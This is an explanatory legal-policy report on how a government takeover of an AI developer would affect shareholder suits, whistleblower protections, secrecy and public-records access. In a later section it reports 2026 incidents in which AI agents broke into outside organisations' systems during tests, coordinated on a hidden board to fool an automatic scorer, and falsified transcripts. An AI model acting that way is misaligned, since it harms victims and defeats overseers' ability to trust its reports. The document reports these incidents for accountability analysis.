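After a takeover, there would be no shareholders for new false statements to deceive. Even if the government sold investments in its laboratory, the Exchange Act exempts federal departments, independent establishments and wholly owned lending agencies, as well as officials carrying out their duties, unless a provision specifically names them (15 U.S.C. 78c(c)). The exemption might not cover a government corporation that developed AI, because it would not be a lending agency and might not count as an independent establishment.

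Congress could require a federal AI corporation to file regular reports with the SEC by naming it in a statute. It ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority to file them in 2004 because investors hold the authority's bonds. If the AI corporation also sold bonds to investors and Congress applied the same rule, outsiders would at least get an annual account of its main risks.

### If a conservator takes control

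A 2008 law gave the powers of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's shareholders to the companies' conservator, a federal agency. In *Perry Capital v. Mnuchin* (2017), an appeals court held that those powers include the right to bring derivative suits. The shareholders wanted to sue over the conservator's own conduct, but the court refused to make an exception, so the agency would have had to sue itself for such a suit to go ahead.

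A conservator with the same powers at Anthropic would hold the votes of the founders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the public. At OpenAI, it would take over the Foundation's power to appoint directors. The arrangements that protect both companies' missions from investors would not protect them from the government.

Executives could still face some claims. After the SEC accused Fannie Mae's former chief executive of misleading investors before the takeover, he argued that the Exchange Act did not apply because Fannie Mae was a federal establishment. A judge rejected the argument in 2012.

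Shareholders have also won one large case against a conservator. Under the 2008 rescue, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid the Treasury a fixed dividend. In 2012 their conservator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, agreed with the Treasury to replace that dividend with a payment of nearly everything the companies earned, known as the Net Worth Sweep. This left nothing for the private shareholders, who sued on several grounds.

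Most of the shareholders' claims failed. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted within its powers, so the 2008 law barred courts from undoing the arrangement. Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025) reported that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case in which two shareholders argued that the government had taken their property without compensation.

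By the first trial, in 2022, one claim remained, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). It relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten contract term that stops one party from using its discretion to defeat the other's reasonable expectations. That trial ended without a verdict, but in August 2023 a second jury awarded the shareholders $612.4 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in 2025, and on 24 July 2026 an appeals court affirmed the judgment, which interest had raised to $812 million.

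The contract claim survived because the shareholders asked for damages for a broken agreement. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, *Collins* dealt only with a request for an order under the 2008 law. The agency could have the power to change the dividend and still owe money for breaching the shareholders' contracts. The claim also belonged to the shareholders personally, so it had not passed to the agency as conservator. The court refused to make the agency return $48 billion, because that would have interfered with its work as conservator.

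A safety pledge could get similar protection if the developer wrote it into its charter, which courts treat as a contract with the shareholders. If a conservator then released an untested model, the shareholders could seek damages, but only if the release had lowered the value of their shares. They might also wait a long time, since the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders sued in 2013 and the appeals court affirmed their award 13 years later.

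### If the government owns only some of the shares

When the government buys a minority stake, the other shareholders keep all their claims, because the Exchange Act's exemption protects the government, not the company. But the stake can make directors harder to defeat in an election. The government promised to vote its 9.9% of Intel with the directors on most questions, so if everyone voted, opponents would need about 55.5% of the remaining votes.

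A stake like this in Anthropic would barely change who runs it, because the founders and the Trust already outvote everyone else. Even if the government bought every Class A share, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote. To control the board, it would need the cooperation of the founders and the Trust, or an Act of Congress.

If a company has ordinary shares, a government with a majority stake could choose its directors. Under Delaware law, a private owner with that much control owes duties to the other shareholders, but the government may not owe them. In 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued the insurer AIG, and the government received almost 80% of the company. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued the bank for breaching those duties. In 2014 an appeals court held that federal law displaced the Delaware duties.

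If the government used a majority stake to make a developer skip its outside testing, the other shareholders could sue the directors who went along with it, but they perhaps could not sue the government. A golden share could leave even fewer people able to sue. Nippon Steel bought all of US Steel's ordinary shares, so the company has no public shareholders to object when the president uses his golden-share veto.

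## Employees who report broken pledges

In the test case, the false statement could stand for years unless someone inside the developer speaks up. Suppose a researcher there learns that the promised outside test never took place. Dozens of separate federal and state laws protect whistleblowers in the United States, and each covers certain employees who report certain things to certain people. If her report meets all three of a law's conditions, it is a protected disclosure, and her employer may not punish her for making it.

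A takeover would change which laws protect the researcher. At a civilian agency, she would have wider legal rights than at a private company, but the officials who enforce those rights now answer to the president. At an intelligence agency, she would have far fewer rights.

### At a private developer

According to AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, a developer of the most capable models may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. If the framework included the promise of outside testing, the researcher could report both the missing test and the false statement.

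The law covers reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not to reporters or customers. It exempts reports to the attorney general from public-records requests. An anonymised summary of these reports is due every year from January 2027, so there are no figures yet on how often employees use the law.

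SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators narrowed the group late in the process. A researcher who runs safety evaluations would qualify, but a chip designer might not. The narrowing matters less in the test case because an older California statute protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the authorities or to a manager. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its framework, so the chip designer could rely on the older statute.

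If the developer fired the researcher, she would only need to show that her report contributed to the decision. The developer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge could also protect her job while the case continued. The burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the firing, but outsiders cannot tell who is right.

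#### Securities laws

Two federal laws protect employees who report fraud against investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies with publicly registered securities, which now include Anthropic but probably not OpenAI. An employee can report suspected fraud to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. If the company retaliates, she can complain to the Labor Department and later take the case to federal court. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that she does not have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate.

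But the researcher would have to link the missing test to a fraud on shareholders. Christian Nielsen, a fire-safety manager at the engineering company AECOM, complained that a colleague was marking fire-safety designs as reviewed when they had not been. AECOM fired him. In 2014 an appeals court rejected his claim because he could not reasonably have believed that these lapses amounted to shareholder fraud at a company of that size. The researcher would have a better case if the developer had repeated its false claim to investors, or if most of its sales depended on a reputation for safety.

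Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect an employee who goes to the press. Two Boeing auditors told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and Boeing fired them. An appeals court ruled against them in 2011 because the Act does not list reporters among the people whom employees may tell.

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. In a case the size of Vale's $55.9 million settlement, the reward would be between $5.6 million and $16.8 million. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. A researcher who told only her manager would have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

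The SEC also bars companies, whether listed or not, from stopping people from contacting it. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up their right to a whistleblower award. AI developers have also used contracts to keep staff quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

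If the government bought the whole company and the company no longer had registered securities, Sarbanes-Oxley would stop protecting its staff from then on. Buying a minority stake would not affect that protection. A conservatorship would also leave it in place while the company's securities stayed registered, but the conservator might argue that a judge's order to rehire a fired researcher interfered with its powers.

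#### Anthropic's internal policy

Anthropic has its own procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An updated version, published in March 2026, added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, analysed an earlier version and pointed out that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy, because it did not cover other kinds of misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through an outside service. The procedure also seems to cover organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, so testers whom the company had passed over might be able to use it.

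Anthropic's internal reporting channel covers breaches that no law forbids, so it is broader than SB 53 in one respect, but it depends on the company. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps decide on releases, so in the test case the researcher could be reporting a decision to one of the people who made it. The 2024 version of the scaling policy promised a separate route to the board for complaints about the officer. If Anthropic broke its promise not to retaliate, the researcher could argue that the promise was part of her employment contract, but that claim would be much less certain than one under a statute.

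#### When a broken pledge breaks no law

The researcher has the least protection when the promise appears only in a voluntary policy and the developer has not yet said anything false about keeping it. She then has no breach of SB 53 and no fraud to report. She could still report a danger, but only if it met SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. She might struggle to show reasonable cause to believe the risk existed, since the missing test could have been the best evidence of it.

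Sayidali and colleagues explain that most states protect employees only when they report illegal conduct, but New York also protects those who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They argue that a federal law should do the same, because many of the worst risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal.

Six U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law in developing or using AI, security lapses that could let outsiders steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Its chief sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent,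 which a single objection can block. The bill was still pending in early November. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

A rival House proposal combines whistleblower protection with a three-year ban on state laws about model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* (2026). If Congress passed it, courts might have to decide whether the ban also covered SB 53's employee protections.

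None of these bills would guarantee good behaviour. In July 2026 Grassley asked Meta about an allegation that it had fired two employees after they secretly gave his committee information about child safety (EIN Presswire, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*, 2026). Both had received excellent performance reviews, according to the complaint.

### At a civilian agency

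If a civilian agency took over the developer, SB 53 would no longer protect the researcher, but the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 (5 U.S.C. 2302) probably would. It covers reports of illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A report of such a danger is covered even if the danger isn't catastrophic and no one has broken a law.

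The Whistleblower Protection Act lets a researcher at a federal laboratory go to the press, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned its air marshals of a possible hijacking plot, then cancelled their overnight missions to save money on hotels. Robert MacLean, a marshal, told a reporter. The agency restored the missions after members of Congress complained, and fired MacLean in 2006 when it learned that he was the source. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the agency's secrecy rules did not remove his protection, because they were not a statute. A federal laboratory therefore could not remove the researcher's protection merely by writing a rule that made test results confidential.

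A researcher who reports a broken pledge would have to show that the danger was specific. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that a busy parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that accidents there had increased. The Interior Department fired her. An appeals court held in 2010 that her statements about the parkway described a substantial and specific danger, and she won her job back the next year. A missing safety test resembles a missing patrol, but Chambers could point to accidents that had already happened, while the researcher might be able to show only that the test was missing.

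The agency could also argue that releasing the model untested was a policy decision. The Act does not protect someone who merely disagrees with a lawful policy, so the researcher would be much safer if a binding rule had required the test.

#### When reporting is part of the job

Federal employees whose main job is to investigate and report wrongdoing must prove that the agency meant to retaliate, while others need to show only that their report was a contributing factor, according to Senator Grassley's office (Capitol Releases). If the researcher's main job were to check whether the laboratory followed its safety rules, she might face the harder test. *S. 4100* (2026), a Senate bill that Grassley introduced in March 2026, would apply the easier test to everyone.

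The First Amendment would not help her much. Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, claimed that his superiors punished him for writing a memo that said a sheriff's deputy had made serious misstatements to obtain a search warrant. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. If the researcher wrote her memo about the missing test as part of her job, *Garcetti* would defeat a claim based on the memo.

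An employee would have a stronger First Amendment claim if she wrote to a newspaper as a private citizen, though courts would weigh her interest in speaking against the agency's interest in running smoothly. She probably could not win damages. A NASA space centre demoted William Bush, an engineer, after he criticised it in the press. Civil-service officials restored his position and lost pay, but in *Bush v. Lucas* (1983) the Supreme Court refused to let him sue for damages because Congress had already provided a system for federal employees' complaints.

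#### The officials who enforce the law

The researcher's rights therefore depend on two agencies. She would first complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation. If it closed her case or took longer than 120 days, she could go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order her employer to rehire her and pay compensation. She could take the case to a federal appeals court only after the Board ruled.

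Both agencies lost much of their independence in 2025. In February President Trump fired the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, who sued but dropped the case a month later after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. For much of the year Jamieson Greer, the president's trade representative, also ran the office. Trump also fired Cathy Harris, a member of the Board, which left it without enough members to rule on appeals until October. A longer period without enough members, from 2017 to 2022, had created a backlog of about 3,800 cases.

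In June 2026, the day after it decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the case on firing FTC commissioners, the Supreme Court refused to hear Harris's case, so her dismissal stands (Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* argues that an administration threatened by a disclosure could now replace the Board's members with loyalists. Members might still rule against the government, and the researcher could still appeal to judges whom the president cannot fire, but the appeals courts largely accept the Board's findings of fact.

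The Trump administration has also weakened federal employees' protection against dismissal. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, finalised a rule that lets the president move an estimated 50,000 career staff into jobs from which agencies can fire them at will. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover jobs that the government classes as policy-making, so staff moved under the rule must rely on their agency's own procedures. The rule could apply to a researcher who helped write a laboratory's release policy.

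The administration has also dismissed some staff by citing only the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In June 2026 a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to such dismissals, a step it reserves for its most important cases (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). If the administration wins, it may be able to dismiss other employees without the usual hearing.

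#### Government corporations

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects the staff of government corporations from retaliation for protected disclosures, but not from most of the other abuses it forbids. Among government corporations, it covers only those listed in 31 U.S.C. 9101, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. Unless Congress added a new AI corporation to that list, its staff might have no protection under the Act.

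Government corporations also have more freedom than federal agencies over the agreements their staff sign. Agencies must state in their non-disclosure agreements that employees may still report wrongdoing. A bill that Grassley introduced in March 2026 would extend that requirement to corporations such as the TVA (Government Executive, 2026).

### At an intelligence agency

The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and several other agencies. It also lets the president exclude any part of the government whose main work is foreign intelligence, as long as he does so before the agency punishes the employee. A president could therefore remove a federal AI laboratory from the Act without asking Congress, if he could plausibly call it an intelligence unit. Trump interpreted a similar power broadly in March 2025, when he used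 a national-security exception in the labour laws to end union bargaining rights across much of the government, including most of the Department of Veterans Affairs.

Intelligence staff have separate protection under 50 U.S.C. 3234. Its grounds are at least as wide as those for civilian staff and include a substantial and specific danger to the public. But the researcher could report only to her superiors, the agency's head, the director of national intelligence, an inspector general, or the congressional intelligence committees.

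She could not take a reprisal claim to court under this law, which leaves enforcement to the president. An inspector general investigates, and a panel of three inspectors general can review the result, but the panel can only recommend action to the agency. In the test case, the head of the agency may have approved the false statement and would also decide whether to accept the panel's advice.

Even a complaint meant for Congress can be held back. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible. The law gave the acting director of national intelligence seven days to send it to Congress, but he withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. The intelligence committees learned of its existence from the inspector general. Trump fired the inspector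 general in April 2020.

#### Losing a security clearance

An agency can also end the researcher's career by withdrawing her security clearance. The Navy fired Thomas Egan from his job at a nuclear submarine base after denying him a clearance over old criminal convictions and a drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. The Board can check only whether the job needed a clearance and whether the agency followed its procedures.

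Congress has since barred agencies from withdrawing a clearance as a reprisal. But the researcher would appeal within the agency and then to inspectors general, and courts would be unlikely to review the merits. Civilian agencies and contractors can use clearances in the same way. If the government required clearances for everyone working on advanced models, *Egan* would also apply at a private laboratory.

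#### Criminal charges

If the researcher gave classified facts to a reporter, she could go to prison. In the test case, the agency might classify the fact that no outsider had tested the model. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes no exception for disclosures that serve the public. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, helped Pentagon inspectors examine a surveillance programme that he thought wasteful and intrusive, and later talked to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. They dropped all ten the next year in exchange for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour, but by then he had lost his career.

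Leaving the agency would not free an employee to talk. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without the CIA's approval, which he had promised to seek. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over his earnings from it.

The table compares the researcher's position in the three workplaces. The success rates come from different periods and count different things, so they show only that whistleblowers rarely win a formal ruling. Some of those who don't win one settle instead.

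| | Private developer | Civilian agency | Intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Illegality, catastrophic danger, or fraud on investors | Illegality, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger | Much the same as at a civilian agency |
| Who may hear the report | Managers, state attorney general, federal authorities | Anyone, unless the facts are classified or a statute forbids it | Superiors, inspectors general, intelligence committees |
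| Remedy | Her job back, lost pay, damages | Her job back, lost pay, damages | Whatever the agency's head accepts |
| Independent judge | Yes | Only on appeal from a board whose members the president can fire | No |
| Published success rate | 3.6% at the first stage in Sarbanes-Oxley's first three years | Three wins in about 230 rulings by the main appeals court, 1994–2012 | One in 190 claims, in a review reported in 2018 |

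The law professor Richard Moberly calculated the first figure, and the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, compiled the second. The Daily Beast reported the third from an unpublished review of six intelligence agencies. In 2012 Congress strengthened the civilian law's protections and let whistleblowers appeal to other courts, so the second figure probably understates their chances since then.

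### Contractors' staff

If the government controlled the developer through contracts, the researcher would still work for a private company, but she would gain some protection. Two statutes, one for defence contractors (10 U.S.C. 4701) and one for most others (41 U.S.C. 4712), forbid retaliation against contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They partly fill the gap in the laws for private employees, although a court might require the danger to be somehow connected to the contract. The statutes would protect the researcher if she told a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, an inspector general, a member of Congress or the official who oversees the contract, but not if she told a reporter.

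The employee would complain to the agency's inspector general. If the agency rejected her claim or did not act within 210 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. That gives her a more independent judge than a civil servant has.

The protection has a loophole that would matter in a takeover. A contractor may punish an employee if an authorized federal official orders it and leaves the company no choice. A Pentagon official embarrassed by the missing test could, in principle, order the developer to remove the researcher from the project. The Senate has passed a bill to protect contractors' staff when a federal employee orders the reprisal (Congressional Record, 2026), and the House has passed its own version. The two chambers still have to settle their differences, and the House version leaves out intelligence contractors, according to FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded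 Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. Those contractors' staff currently have much the same rights as intelligence officers and cannot sue over retaliation.

Contractors' employees can also sue over the lie itself under the False Claims Act, which lets anyone who knows that a company has cheated the government sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the company pays, usually 15% to 30%. Two members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team alleged that a university laboratory working for the Pentagon had not run required security software, and that the university had reported a false security score. Georgia Tech settled for $875,000 in 2025 without admitting liability, and the two shared about $201,000.

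If the developer's contract required outside testing and the developer claimed payment while hiding that it had skipped the test, the researcher could bring a similar case. She could not if a federal agency ran the laboratory, because the government cannot be made to pay for cheating itself. She might also lose if officials knew the test had been skipped and paid anyway. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that paying despite such knowledge is strong evidence that the broken requirement did not matter to the government.

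## Journalists, outside testers and public records

Employees usually report a broken pledge to a manager or an official, so the public may never hear of it. Most of what outsiders know about AI developers' failures comes from accounts that somebody chose to publish. In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) from several developers broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing. The table shows how three of these cases became public.

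| Whose computers | Who noticed first | Who told the public first | Time from break-in to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days, then 10 |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister | 97 days |
| Three organisations that Anthropic did not name | Anthropic | Anthropic | At least three months for the earliest |

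### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the breach. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's network and that Hugging Face had told law enforcement. Neither the company nor the press knew whose model was responsible, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the story on 20 July without naming a developer.

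OpenAI did not know either. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, while following up a separate alert, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI (2026) admitted its models' role on 21 July. It might well have traced the attack without Hugging Face's post, but once the post was public, it could not have settled the matter privately.

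OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June on-call staff linked an alert to a test run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a software server, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI described these events in its report of 26 August, and Axios reported them under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

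OpenAI also let in outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Their 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a hidden message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

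OpenAI said its models had broken in to get the answers to a test, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and hoped to fool it. Hiding the answers would not stop an agent that was trying to fool the scorer. METR also found small falsifications in about 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated, which is a problem because transcripts are the main evidence outsiders get.

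OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It limited the period under review to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May episodes, and kept its own response out of scope. The investigators spent six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR was free to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and reported that it had not, except where noted in the text. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

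On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. METR has since asked for more access too, and wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results.

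### The Australian portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI discovered the break-in, which Australian officials had not noticed, during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by the Australian Computer Society, reconstructs what happened next from government emails. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, but the company did not write to the agency that runs the portal until 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from the break-in and reports that staff checked the mailbox only once a day. OpenAI said it spent the last month of that delay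 "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six case reports. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the Australian case was not among them, probably because OpenAI puts cases that affect other organisations on a slower track.

The officials did not rush to publish either. The agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to announce anything unless both sides agreed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese finally disclosed the break-in on 23 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

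The government then set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime. OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company described activity affecting four Australian public bodies. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI said it would support mandatory incident reporting. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company had recently told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

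In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. They show that the prime minister's office did not learn of OpenAI's email for nine days. As a private company, OpenAI had no similar duty to make its files public.

### Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's admission also prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company published its account on 30 July.

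The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so they could not have disclosed them. The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident database, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted AI training and tightened its security. Google's Gemini also got into several systems by guessing login details, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

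Reporters did not uncover any of the three cases in the table. They mostly filled in what the official accounts left out, as when ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to the Australian agency. The disclosures also depended on each other, since Hugging Face's post put pressure on OpenAI and OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records.

### What a government could keep secret

If a federal laboratory's agents broke into Hugging Face after a takeover, the company could still publish a description of the attack, as it did in July. But the laboratory could classify its involvement, so Hugging Face might never learn who was responsible, and other developers would then have less reason to check their own tests.

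Under an executive order from 2009, officials may classify information only if its release could damage national security and the government owns, produced or controls it. A private developer's own test results usually fail the second condition, but a federal laboratory's results would meet it. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely enforce that rule, because they do not know what the classified information says.

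Newspapers would keep their right to publish. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop them from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Publishing technical secrets is riskier. In 1979 a judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case about six months later after similar information appeared elsewhere. A report that nobody tested a model would reveal no such design, so a court would be unlikely to block it. Reporters would have more trouble finding a source willing to risk prosecution.

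Former staff would also have trouble publishing. Agencies require people who have had access to certain secrets to submit their writings for review, often for life. Mark Fallon, a former naval investigator, wrote a book about the torture of prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the review delayed it for months. He and four other former officials argued that the system was too vague and too slow, but an appeals court rejected their case in 2021. A researcher who left a federal laboratory and wrote a paper about flaws in its testing could face a similar wait.

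#### Secrets in court

The government can also keep evidence out of a lawsuit by invoking the state secrets privilege. In 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing three civilian engineers among others. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal even though no judge had read the report.

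After the Air Force declassified the report, the families found that it contained evidence of poor maintenance and little about the equipment. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, because the report could still have revealed something about how the bomber worked. Someone injured by a federal laboratory's untested model would need a document much like the one the widows sought.

Press coverage does not end the state secrets privilege. Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo Bay prisoner whom the CIA had tortured, wanted two former CIA contractors to give evidence to a Polish investigation. Newspapers had reported for years that the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the government could still refuse to confirm the prison's existence and could stop the contractors from confirming it. In the test case, the government might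 likewise keep contractors from confirming in court that the outside test never happened, even if a newspaper had already convinced its readers of this.

#### Outside testers

METR's investigators entered OpenAI's offices nine days after the company linked its agents to the attack. At a classified laboratory, each investigator would need a security clearance, which generally requires US citizenship and can take months. An official would also have to agree that they needed the information. Courts would rarely question a refusal. Foreign testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would depend on agreements between their governments and the US government.

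Testers with security clearances would also be unable to publish as METR did. METR negotiated its redactions with OpenAI and could warn readers if it thought something important was missing. A tester who disclosed classified findings without permission could go to prison.

A civilian laboratory that kept its work unclassified could admit outside testers on the same terms as OpenAI does, or on better ones. The National Transportation Safety Board already investigates crashes of civilian agencies' aircraft, but not those of the armed forces or intelligence agencies. An AI investigator with similar powers would probably also be unable to investigate the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

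In the test case, reporters can check a private developer's false claim by calling the few groups that test advanced models and asking whether they tested this one. If every tester at a federal laboratory had to keep even their involvement secret, reporters would learn nothing from their silence.

### What the public could ask for

A takeover would also let the public request the developer's records under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (5 U.S.C. 552), which does not cover private developers. Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason, and can sue if the agency refuses. The Act covers government corporations and "government controlled" corporations as well as departments, so it would apply to a body like the TVA, but Congress could exempt an AI corporation when creating it.

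The Act does not cover private companies, even those that work for the government. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data behind a diabetes study the government had paid for. The Supreme Court held that the data belonged to the private researchers, because the agency had never obtained it. If the government controlled a developer only through contracts or a small stake, the public could request only the records the developer had given to an agency, and the agency could withhold confidential business information.

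A conservatorship might not help public access much either. In 2011 an appeals court refused to order the release of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's records of political donations. Their conservator had the legal right to the documents, but its staff had never read or used them, so they did not count as agency records. Under that reasoning, officials could keep a developer's test results from the public by not reading or using them.

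Agencies are slow to answer public records requests. They have 20 working days to respond and can take 10 more in unusual cases. The Justice Department counted about 267,000 overdue requests at the end of September 2024, a third more than a year earlier. Even requests that agencies classed as simple took well over 20 working days on average, and complicated ones can take years. Journalists can ask for faster processing if the public urgently needs the information.

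### Asking for the missing test report

Suppose a civilian agency runs the developer in the test case, and a reporter requests the report of the outside test, which does not exist. The Act does not require agencies to create records, but the agency would have to search for the report and answer that it found nothing. That answer would be valuable evidence against the agency's public statement that outsiders tested the model.

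The agency could say that the testers kept their report, so the reporter should also request the testers' contracts, invoices and visitor records, and the emails about the decision to release the model. If the test never happened, the agency would have no invoices for it. The agency would find it hard to withhold the contracts, apart from confidential business details.

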